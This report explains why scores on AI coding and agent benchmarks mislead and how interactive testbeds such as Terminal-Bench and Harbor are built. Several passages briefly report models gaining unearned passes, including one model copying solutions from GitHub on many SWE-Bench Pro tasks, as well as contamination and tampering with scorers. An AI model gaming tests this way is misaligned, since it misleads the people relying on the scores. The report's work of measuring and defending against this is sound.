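Developers can raise a score even if no test problems leak. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task "specified precisely enough to benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimize for". An automatic test needs a defined task, a starting state and a rule for success. Reinforcement learning needs the same things, and it can use the scorer's output as the reward. For example, Harbor, a leading platform for running agent evaluations, is also a training platform.

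Developers can train a model on tasks like those in a benchmark, but the model may gain the ability being tested or only a higher score. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen tested this in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) by training Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks the model passed, or zero if it broke existing behaviour that the tests protected.

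The trained model did better than the original on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work through a command line. Four of the six benchmarks came out after the training tasks had been collected, and no training task overlapped with any of the six. Judging from the transcripts, the model seems to have learned to finish its work. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 checks, while the trained model passed all 137.

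Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI and used the company's own tasks, and most of their scores come from single runs. All six benchmarks, like the training tasks, combine a precise request with an automatic check. The gains are therefore weak evidence of improvement on vague requests or on work that can't be scored automatically. Similarity to the training data also mattered in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), where training on machine-checked proofs improved results on three unseen benchmarks and scores were highest on the one most like the training data.

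The MuSR experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues look more like a case of scores rising without a gain in ability. When they trained Olmo 3 only on duplicates of half the problems, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related test of detective puzzles. The puzzles are a weak control, because Olmo scored near chance on them both before and after training. Similar training with MBPP also raised accuracy on a different set of programming exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model starts well above chance. A gain on the first benchmark alone would then suggest that the model had learned the test.

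The quality of the training scorer also matters, because weak checks reward the model for taking shortcuts. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of the tasks in a large public training collection. They kept fewer than 30% of the tasks and added a penalty for repetitive behaviour. Training then produced gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1 that were on average 30% larger than those from the original collection.

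Developers also inflate a score when they test several versions of an agent and report the best result. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions on 500 problems, and each would solve 75% of such problems in the long run. The standard error of each score is 1.9 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 3 points too high on average. Versions of one agent share many failures, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still change the ranking when the leaders are close.

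### When the leaders bunch together

A test saturates when it can no longer separate the best systems, which can happen while their scores are still well below 100%. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the scores of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 and 3.6 points two years later, when all ten scored between 76% and 80%.

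Liu and colleagues found that only 164 of the 500 problems could affect the order of the top ten agents on the leaderboard when they retrieved it in July 2026. All ten agents had solved the same 285 problems, and none had solved another 51. The two leading agents were tied at 396 problems solved, although each had solved 18 that the other had failed.

The analysis compared neighbours in the ranking with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems that exactly one of the two systems solved and checks whether they split more unevenly than chance would produce. The test distinguished none of the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top 30 agents. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 problems and a much wider spread of scores, it distinguished 14 of 23 pairs.

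### When errors in the answer key exceed the gaps

As scores rise, flawed problems make up more of the remaining failures. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so an agent could fix the fault correctly and still fail the tests.

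That share comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Flawed problems can also reward contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted, and it roughly identified the software release the parameter came from.

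Tests can also accept wrong solutions. Dong and colleagues used results from stricter tests that other researchers had written for SWE-bench Verified. For the median agent in the top 30, the stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that had passed the original tests. This rate varied between agents by about 2 percentage points, or roughly eight problems for an agent that passes 390, while agents next to each other in the ranking were typically one or two problems apart.

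Correcting these errors swapped the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents in the ranking that had not been exactly tied. Removing the same share of passes at random swapped about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The correction still helped identify the leaders, because the group indistinguishable from the top agent shrank from 23 to five.

Relaxing overly strict tests also changes the ranking. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) recalculated the top 30, counting a flagged problem as solved whenever relaxing its tests changed the agent's result. The agent in third place moved to first, and one that had tied for sixth moved to second.

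Fixed tasks cause similar trouble in interactive tests, as the faulty tasks in τ-bench showed. An agent on Terminal-Bench sees the results of its own commands, but the tasks are public and do not change. Dong and colleagues could not separate the top ten on version 2.0. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for passes that agents had not earned on version 2.1, and found them on three of 67 tasks for Claude Opus 5 (4.5%, with a 95% range from 1.5% to 12.4%) and one of 67 for Claude Fable 5.

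### What a pass/fail score discards

Most agent benchmarks score each run only as pass or fail, so a program that barely meets a speed target counts the same as one that runs ten times faster. Dong and colleagues re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks to measure what information this loses.

Dong and colleagues' clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that gives each solution a numerical score. With the full scores, the top ten models fell into three statistically distinct groups. When they instead counted a run as a pass if it reached the median human's score, the ten models became indistinguishable. Nearly half of all runs had beaten that score, but the pass/fail results didn't show by how much.

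A higher pass mark only moves the problem. Requiring a model to match the contest winner split the newest top ten into two groups but gave 89% of the earlier models zero on every task. Dong and colleagues instead propose a graded score:

$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

Here J is the measured quantity, such as a program's speed, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong reference solution. G is 1 if the result is valid and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert made it four times faster:

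| Agent's speedup | Valid result? | Pass/fail against the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8× | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2× | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4× | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 16× | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 100× | Yes | 1 | 3 (3.3 before the limit) |
| 100× | No | 0 | 0 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal ratios, so each doubling of speed adds half a point in this example. The limit of 3 stops one task from dominating the average. Without it, a task on which the expert had gained only 0.1% would have made up a third of the total on one benchmark.

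On ALE-Bench, the graded score restored the three groups. It didn't help on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where pass/fail scoring already separated the top ten into four groups and graded scoring separated them into three. The method also requires each task to have a suitable quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found one in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 but in none of the 30 they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, where the tests check only whether the code behaves correctly.

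Failed attempts at coding tasks still differ in quality. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) graded 3,606 failed solutions from 15 systems against written criteria. Ranking the systems by those grades alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them by pass rate, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Failed solutions therefore provide information about how systems compare, but this result does not show that the grades could separate systems with equal pass rates.

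### Who still reports SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, it urged other developers to do the same and report SWE-Bench Pro for now. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, from seven developers. The last card for a flagship model to include SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI still lists the benchmark, using 484 of its problems, but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

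OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for less than five months. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, and named no replacement. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, as The Decoder reported.

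Scale AI, which developed the benchmark, then repaired it with Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes 404 hours of work by 23 engineers. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the set. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of the repaired tasks the only task-specific change was to the grading files. The team also cut off internet access during the test. Earlier, one model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it passed only 237 of those once GitHub was blocked.

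On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Correcting the answer key therefore left the best systems almost no room to improve. The weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%, so the set can still distinguish less capable systems. Scores on a harder subset range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it has only 51 tasks, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points.

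### Hidden, refreshed and graded tests

Keeping problems private makes them harder to train on. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the work, though it calls this approach resource-intensive. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, since outsiders can't inspect the tasks or the answer key, and it doesn't stop developers from training on similar problems.

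Refreshed tests replace old problems with new ones, which test builders can write themselves or draw from later records of use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) classes refreshing as a way to prevent contamination rather than detect it, and notes that it requires continuous maintenance. For example, version 3 of Terminal-Bench came out on 30 July 2026, and version 4 followed on 28 August with eight tasks removed and 19 fixed.

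New versions of a benchmark also make old scores hard to compare. In the model cards that Dong and colleagues reviewed, only about a third of the results on agent benchmarks could be compared with those of the same developer's previous flagship. Evaluators can link the scales of two versions by running a few reference agents on both, which is cheaper than re-running every old model. In a trial on ALE-Bench, this method used three reference agents and came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy of re-running every model.

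Graded scoring can be the easiest remedy when a test already measures a suitable quantity. In a small re-run of Terminal-Bench tasks, Dong and colleagues needed only one or two extra lines of code per task to record it. Three of the models had tied overall under pass/fail scoring. On one task, all three passed every time, but one reached a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two reached 1.3 times. Graded scoring still needs strong reference solutions and reliable validity checks, because agents can exploit a numerical target just as they can exploit a pass mark.

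Keeping a test fixed also has advantages. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks coordinate research by giving everyone a shared target, and cite the statistician David Donoho, who called them the "secret sauce" of progress in machine learning over the past 50 years. We can't test that claim by rerunning those decades without benchmarks. But a fixed test lets a small group compare its system with years of earlier work without running the older systems again. Most of SWE-bench Verified is still useful for such comparisons. Across all 134 submissions that Liu and colleagues analysed, 94% of its problems separated at least one system from the others.

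## The same tasks tested with and without interaction

A fixed problem set, even when refreshed or graded more finely, tests only what a system does with a given input. Researchers can find out what this misses by running the same tasks in fixed and interactive forms and comparing the scores. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of the team works at Meta.

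InteractiveWorld simulates homes and workplaces to test assistants meant for smart glasses. The assistant sees what the wearer sees, but it can only talk, so the wearer does the physical work. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the wearer. The 120 tasks fall into six families of 20, ranging from finding lost objects to guiding a blind person through a kitchen.

### One task in two forms

In one of the Finding tasks, the wearer needs two identical bottles of coconut milk that are in different places. The interactive version runs as follows:

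1. The wearer carries out a scripted opening, which gives the assistant a chance to see where the bottles are.
2. The wearer asks for help. The assistant can stay silent, give an instruction, correct a mistake or declare the task finished.
3. The wearer turns an instruction into commands such as "walk", "open" and "grab", and the simulator carries out one command at a time.
4. After each command the assistant receives new images and chooses again.
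5. When the assistant declares the task finished, or the episode reaches its limit, the simulator checks whether both bottles are on the right tray.

For the fixed version, Wang and colleagues stopped the recorded episode just before the assistant had to respond. The model gets the images up to that point and a question about where the two bottles are. The correct answer is that one is in the kitchen fridge and the other is on a table in the garden. A judge model accepts any wording that gives the key facts without a harmful contradiction. A model that gives both locations passes this version, but it can still fail the interactive version, for example by declaring the task finished when only one bottle is on the tray.

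The two forms differ more in the Prevention family, where the assistant should stop the wearer from making a mistake. In one task, the wearer says that some dough is ready and will go straight into the oven, although it still needs an X cut into its surface. The fixed question is whether the assistant should interrupt, and the correct answer is yes, followed by the right steps. In the interactive version, nobody asks the assistant this. The wearer follows a private plan that is mostly correct, but puts the uncut dough in the oven unless the assistant speaks up. The assistant passes only if the dough is cut before baking begins and ends up in a closed, running oven.

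As a control, Wang and colleagues ran the tasks with a perfect assistant and with no assistant. The simulated wearer completed every task with the assistant and none without it, so the tasks are possible but the wearer can't do them alone.

### Scores in both versions

Wang and colleagues give the fixed scores only by family. The overall fixed scores, rankings and rank correlation below were calculated for this report from their results.

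| Model | Fixed version | Interactive version | Place, fixed | Place, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7% | 41.7% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 30.8% | 2= | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3% | 31.7% | 2= | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 30.0% | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2% | 33.3% | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 20.8% | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 20.0% | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 28.3% | 8 | 6 |

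Every model did worse in the interactive version, by 24 points on average. The rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.78, and two random orderings of eight systems would agree this closely less than one time in 40. Scores on the fixed questions therefore predict the interactive ranking fairly well, with some exceptions. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 was last on the fixed questions, almost 12 points behind the next model, but beat both GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the interactive version.

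The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of task. The averages in the last column are again calculated from the published scores.

| Family | What the fixed question asks for | Claude Fable 5.1, fixed → interactive | Average of eight models, fixed → interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The next instruction | 45% → 20% | 43.8% → 12.5% |
| Planning | The whole plan | 65% → 25% | 48.1% → 18.8% |
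| Accessibility | The next instruction | 65% → 30% | 52.5% → 31.3% |
| Decision | An answer or choice | 70% → 85% | 65.0% → 60.6% |
| Prevention | Whether to stop the wearer, and why | 75% → 50% | 67.5% → 28.1% |
| Finding | Where an object is | 50% → 40% | 46.9% → 26.3% |

### What interaction adds

The average score on decision tasks, which often depend on a single judgement about a scene, barely changed. Scores fell much more on tasks where the assistant had to notice something unprompted or complete a long task.

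On Prevention, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75% with the fixed question and 15% in interaction. The fixed question prompts the model to consider a warning at the right moment, but in interaction the model has to recognise that moment on its own. Wang and colleagues scored timing separately, checking whether the assistant's first relevant remark came neither too early nor too late to help. Of the twelve models they tested interactively, Claude Opus 5 had the highest timing score, at 53.4%.

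An assistant also has to give instructions that the wearer can carry out. GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the four models without a fixed score, averaged almost the same as Claude Fable 5.1 across nine separately scored abilities (58.2% and 59.2%). But it scored about 10 points lower on giving clear instructions, and completed 30.0% of the tasks, compared with Fable's 41.7%. A comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence that communication caused the difference.

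Each action changes the scene, and the assistant has to keep track of those changes. In 70% to 86% of failed runs, depending on the model, the first serious error was misreading the scene or losing track of events. When Wang and colleagues let three assistants keep written notes, the assistants' scores on Prevention and Finding rose by 5 to 15 points, although two of them did slightly worse on Planning.

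Interaction can also make a task easier. An assistant that gives a poor instruction can see the result and correct it. Some assistants asked the wearer to look around, or to turn a package over to show the label. In the fixed version, a model can't ask for a better view, and questions without enough evidence in the images counted as failures. This may be why models passed some tasks only in the interactive version.

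### How much of the drop interaction explains

With 20 tasks per family, one task is worth 5 points. Fable's rise on Decision comes from three tasks and could easily be chance. Its 25-point fall on Prevention comes from five tasks and is less than twice its standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Its overall fall of 20 points is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The evidence for a fall on Prevention is stronger than Fable's result alone suggests, because all eight models did worse there.

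The reversal involving Claude Opus 4.8 is less certain. Opus 4.8 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7.5 points in interaction, with a standard error of about 5.5. Each model also answered each fixed question only once, so the order of models with close scores could change in another run.

A bigger problem is that the two versions require different amounts of work. In Guidance and Accessibility, the fixed question requires only the next instruction, while the interactive version requires the whole job. A model that gets each of eight independent steps right 90% of the time will get all eight right only 43% of the time, so scores can fall sharply even if interaction requires no new ability. Success was about 43 points lower on the longest tasks in a family than on the shortest, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Wang and colleagues call the result provisional and note that longer tasks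 may be harder in other ways.

Wang and colleagues also report the average share of each task's goals that were met, which gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Across the eight models, that share is 43.3%, compared with 29.6% for complete success and 54.0% on the fixed questions. Counting partial success cuts the gap with the fixed questions from 24 points to 11. The correction is imperfect because a task's goals can differ in difficulty, and it can't be applied to Prevention, which is scored all or nothing.

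The scoring also differs. The simulator checks where objects are and what state they are in, whereas a model judges the fixed answers, and Wang and colleagues give no error rate for that model. A lenient judge would make the drop look larger than it is, but treating questions with too little evidence as failures makes it look smaller.

Finally, the simulated wearer may fail to work out where a bottle is or repair a bad plan when a real person might succeed, so the interactive scores may understate how often an assistant would be useful. To check the simulation, Wang and colleagues had three people play the wearer on 36 of the tasks with four of the assistants. Fable's success rate averaged 42.6% with the people and 36.1% with Gemini as the wearer. For the other three assistants, the two rates were within 3 points of each other. This supports using a model to follow instructions in the simulator,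 but the people were also working in the simulator rather than doing their own chores.

### Coding tasks with the same scorer

A cleaner comparison keeps the task and the scorer the same and changes only how the system learns what to do. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) ran 75 coding tasks from three existing benchmarks in two ways. In one, the agent received complete instructions at the start. In the other, a simulated developer began with a vague request, inspected the agent's code and revealed the requirements gradually. Each task's original scorer graded the final code in both versions.

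| Model | Complete instructions | Requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

All five models did worse, as in InteractiveWorld, and the two leaders lost about half their successes. Sonnet rose from last to third, which gives a rank correlation of 0.7 by the formula used earlier, but its margins over the two models it overtook are small enough to be chance. Opus's lead over Sonnet shrank more clearly, from 29 points to 8.

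Raghavendra and colleagues examined 287 failed runs and had a model label the causes. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. About 12% were for requirements the simulated developer had never mentioned. These failures are the test's fault and make the drop look larger than it should. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better with a more forthcoming developer, who supplied requirements when asked. It reached 29.3%, still 19 points below its score with complete instructions.

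The same pattern appears in shorter tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models 627 instructions for tasks such as solving maths problems, writing code and querying databases. They gave each instruction either all at once or piece by piece, and scored the final answers the same way. Every model scored lower when the instructions came piece by piece, by between 0.137 and 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least.

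Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies were part of the problem. They replayed the same user messages but replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovers roughly a seventh of the average drop. On tasks scored as pass or fail, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Some of these results would have changed in any rerun, because the models' answers vary. The earlier replies did some harm overall but also contained useful work, and removing them lowered the average score on coding tasks by 0.133.

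### When interaction raises the score

Interaction can also raise scores. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 puzzles, each a strange short story with a hidden explanation. No model solved any puzzle from the story alone. When the models had up to 20 rounds to ask a judge yes-or-no questions or propose a solution, they solved between 4.3% and 30.4% of the puzzles. The puzzles were chosen because their stories leave out information needed to solve them, so the zero scores are weak evidence of how well the models reason.

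Yue and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 52 hard maths problems. A judge with the worked solution told the model whether its intermediate claims were true. The models did much better with this feedback than with repeated independent attempts that used roughly the same amount of text. Yue and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts underestimate what models can do. But the judge also gives away part of the solution. One problem is to count the lists of numbers that a certain operation can never turn into all zeros. The model guessed the exact condition that separates these lists from the rest. The judge confirmed the condition, which a model working alone would have had to establish for itself, and only a short piece of counting remained.

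These results are compatible with those from SWE-INTERACT. Scores fell when the interactive version withheld information that the fixed version supplied at the start, and rose when it added information that the fixed version lacked. The size of a drop therefore doesn't show how bad a model is at interacting. Changes in the models' ranking are more informative, because all the models face the same change in conditions.

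The ranking of agents can also depend on how long the interaction lasts. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had eleven coding agents work on 72 tasks with a simulated user, and ran the tests after every turn. After one turn, Claude Fable 5.1 had solved the most tasks, with 31.9%, while GPT-6 Astra had solved 12.5%. After eight turns, Astra was first with 81.9% and Fable had 76.4%, counting the tasks Fable refused as failures. The top five agents finished within four tasks of each other, so their final order is uncertain. Changes in rank were larger further down, where GLM-5.3 dropped from third to tenth. The rank correlation between the first-turn and eighth-turn orders, calculated from the published results, is only about 0.15, so the first-turn order was a poor guide to the final one.

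*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on the same questions with and without real users. The 396 multiple-choice questions covered maths, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a widely used test. Without users, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When people answered the questions after chatting with one of the models, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves.

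Results on individual questions also differed. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using that model was about 0.45. It would have been at least 0.88 if the two had differed only by sampling noise. People often left out part of the question, which made it ambiguous, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes. The fixed test ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated how much these users would gain from the better one.

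## How a shared interactive testbed is built and extended

Each of these comparisons needed a working environment, such as InteractiveWorld's simulated homes. Research groups can share a testbed to spread the effort of building one. Other groups can then run their own agents in it, change its settings and add tasks, provided its builders have kept the agents, settings and tasks separate.

### The parts of a testbed

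The table below breaks two testbeds down into their parts. One is a simulated shop like the one in the refund example, and the other is Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a Linux computer.

| Part | Simulated shop | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| World state: everything that can change | Orders, payments and customer profiles | Files, installed programs and running processes |
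| Observations: what the agent receives | The customer's messages and the results of look-ups | Text on the terminal screen |
| Permitted actions | Replies, look-ups and refunds | Typed commands |
| Rules of change | The shop's software and the simulated customer's instructions | The operating system and its programs |
| Task definition | The customer's goal, the starting records and the shop's policy | A written instruction, the starting files and the tests |
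| Reset | Restore the original database | Start a new container |
| Scorer | Compare the final database with the correct one | Run the tests on what the agent leaves behind |
| Log | The conversation and tool calls | The terminal record |

The reset matters because actions leave traces. If one agent's refund stayed in the database, the next agent would find the money already returned.

### A Terminal-Bench task from start to finish

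According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first version of Terminal-Bench and released it in May 2025 with 80 tasks. In one laboratory science task, described in Terminal-Bench's launch post, the agent gets a file containing a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light, and has to fit curves to two known peaks. Scientists usually give peak positions in wavenumbers, but this file uses wavelengths, so the peaks are not at their textbook positions.

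Terminal-Bench now runs on Harbor, a harness from the same team. A Harbor task is a folder with an instruction, settings, tests, usually a reference solution, and a recipe for a container, which is an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Harbor's *Task Structure* and the rest of its documentation describe a run as follows:

1. Harbor builds or downloads the container and starts it with the task's files inside. The settings fix its processors, memory, internet access and time limits.
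2. The agent receives the instruction. Terminus-2, Harbor's reference agent, runs outside the container and controls a terminal session inside it.
3. The model reads the screen and chooses keystrokes, for example to display the data file or run a Python script. The container executes them and the model reads the result. This repeats until the agent stops or runs out of time.
4. Harbor copies the tests into the container and runs them. For the spectrum, a test can compare the fitted peaks with the correct ones.
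5. The test script writes a reward to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Harbor saves it along with the logs.

In the launch post's example, Terminus, the predecessor of Terminus-2, looked for the peaks at their usual positions in wavenumbers. The fitting program ran without trouble, but its results included negative heights and enormous widths. The agent said it was checking whether the numbers made sense, but did not notice that they were impossible. It had to discover for itself that the units needed converting, which a written question about unit conversion would have made clear.

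The tests are added only after the agent has finished, so it can't read them in advance. In the original format, task authors sometimes copied the tests into the container by mistake. According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, the new folder structure prevents this. Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench also runs the tests in a second container and transfers only the agent's output to it. This blocks many ways of tampering with the scorer and lets maintainers re-score saved output after correcting a test.

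Users can also swap the agent without changing the task. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 solves 83.4% of tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% with Terminus-2. Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% with Terminus-2. The stated margins are about 2 points, so the gap for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but each entry measures a model together with a particular agent program. The developers kept Terminus simple so it would not favour one company's models.

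### Tileworld and Phoenix

Very little happens in the spectrum's container unless the agent causes it. In Tileworld, which Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990, the world changes while the agent thinks. Tileworld is a grid of tiles, holes and obstacles. The agent moves one square at a time, pushes tiles into holes and earns points when it fills a hole. Holes appear and disappear, so one may vanish while the agent is fetching a tile for it.

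The experimenter can set how fast the world changes, how often obstacles appear, how much holes differ in value and difficulty, and whether a hole's value drops suddenly or gradually. Other settings control the agent, including how fast it thinks relative to how fast it moves. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of reasoning to depend on the environment, and they could test this by changing one setting while keeping the rest fixed, much as Hooker later recommended for algorithms.

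Their agent could choose between holes by estimating the points each would bring for the distance travelled:

$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{d(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,d(h,t_i)}$$

Here d(a,h) is the distance from the agent to the hole, n is the number of tiles the hole needs and d(h,tᵢ) is the distance from the hole to the i-th nearest tile. The factor of 2 covers the trip out and back. Suppose one hole is worth 60 points, lies five squares away and needs two tiles, which are two and three squares from it. Its value is 60 / (5 + 4 + 6), or 4. A second hole is worth 30 points, lies three squares away and needs one tile, which is one square from it. Its value is 30 / (3 + 2), or 6, so the agent should fill the second hole first.

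Such comparisons take time, so the agent had a filter that ignored new holes while it was busy, unless a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set threshold. The higher the threshold, the more the agent stuck to its plans instead of reconsidering them. The first experiments varied this threshold, the speed of the world and the method of choosing between holes. The preliminary results gave little evidence that the filter helped, apparently because deliberation in Tileworld was so quick that skipping it saved little time.

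In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff got a clearer answer by using a simplified Tileworld to compare "bold" agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. But cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they stopped pursuing holes that had disappeared. A test at only one speed would have missed this reversal. Steve Hanks later questioned whether such results hold outside small artificial worlds.

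Cohen and Hart's forest-fire simulator, Phoenix, is closer to a real problem. How fast its fires spread depends on wind, moisture, vegetation and terrain. An agent called the fireboss directs bulldozers that clear strips of land to contain the fire. Each bulldozer sees only its surroundings and has simple reflexes to keep it out of danger, while the fireboss plans more slowly, using incomplete reports.

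Phoenix also has adjustable parameters, such as the wind speed and how far a fire spreads during a given amount of thinking. Experimenters can use it to study the same question about deliberation as in Tileworld, in a setting where the harm from delay is obvious. Terrain, weather and coordination between agents all affect the outcome, so it's harder to trace a failure to one cause than in Tileworld. But there is more reason to think that a cause found in Phoenix matters for fighting fires.

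### Letting other groups add tasks

Researchers can use a testbed's parameters to vary only what its builders made adjustable. To study something else, they need to add their own tasks. In *GameBots*, Kaminka, Veloso and colleagues (2002) described a testbed with no single benchmark task. They adapted Unreal Tournament, a commercial combat game, so that outside programs could control its characters. The game came with tasks such as capturing the other team's flag, and anyone could change its rules, maps and characters.

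A GameBots agent received sensory information from the game server over a network connection and sent back actions. Kaminka and colleagues compared the agent program to a brain and the server to a body. The interface determined what the agent could sense and do but not how it reasoned, and it put programs and human players on nearly equal terms. When someone added a game, existing agents could connect to it without new infrastructure. One student turned the combat game into a version of the board game Cluedo in which characters interacted with human players.

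A common interface also reduces the work of connecting agents to tasks. Connecting ten agents to 50 tasks individually would require 500 custom connections. With a shared interface, developers adapt each agent and each task once, for a total of 60 adaptations.

Harbor applies the same idea to containers. It has separate interfaces for agents and for the services that run containers, and each task includes its own scorer. An agent can run inside the container or control it from outside. Installing the agent in the container is usually quicker, but according to the launch post for Terminal-Bench, this can fail when a realistic task includes problems such as an outdated version of Python or a broken network. A group can use only the parts it needs. For example, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used the official agent unmodified as its starting point,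 and divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for the final test.

Harbor's registry also distributes other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, which users can download and run with one command. Harbor tasks can also run in other harnesses. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0* provides the 89 tasks for Inspect, and Meridian Labs' *Task Format* explains how to use Harbor's task folders there. Inspect users don't have to rebuild the tasks, but their scores may differ if they use a different agent, time limit or hardware.

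### Review and versions

Good tasks are harder to add than tasks in general. In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, Bercovich argues that people tend to write tasks like prompts, which are meant to help an agent succeed. A test should instead state the goal clearly and leave the agent to find the method. He also thinks the difficulty should come from the problem, not from a fussy output format or an assumption known only to the task's author.

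Contributors to Terminal-Bench 3 first had to get a maintainer's approval for a task idea. The finished task then went through automatic checks, an AI judge, trial runs and human reviewers, including experts in its subject. The trial runs used the reference solution to check whether the task could be solved, a leading agent to gauge its difficulty, and an agent that tried to cheat to look for ways around the tests.

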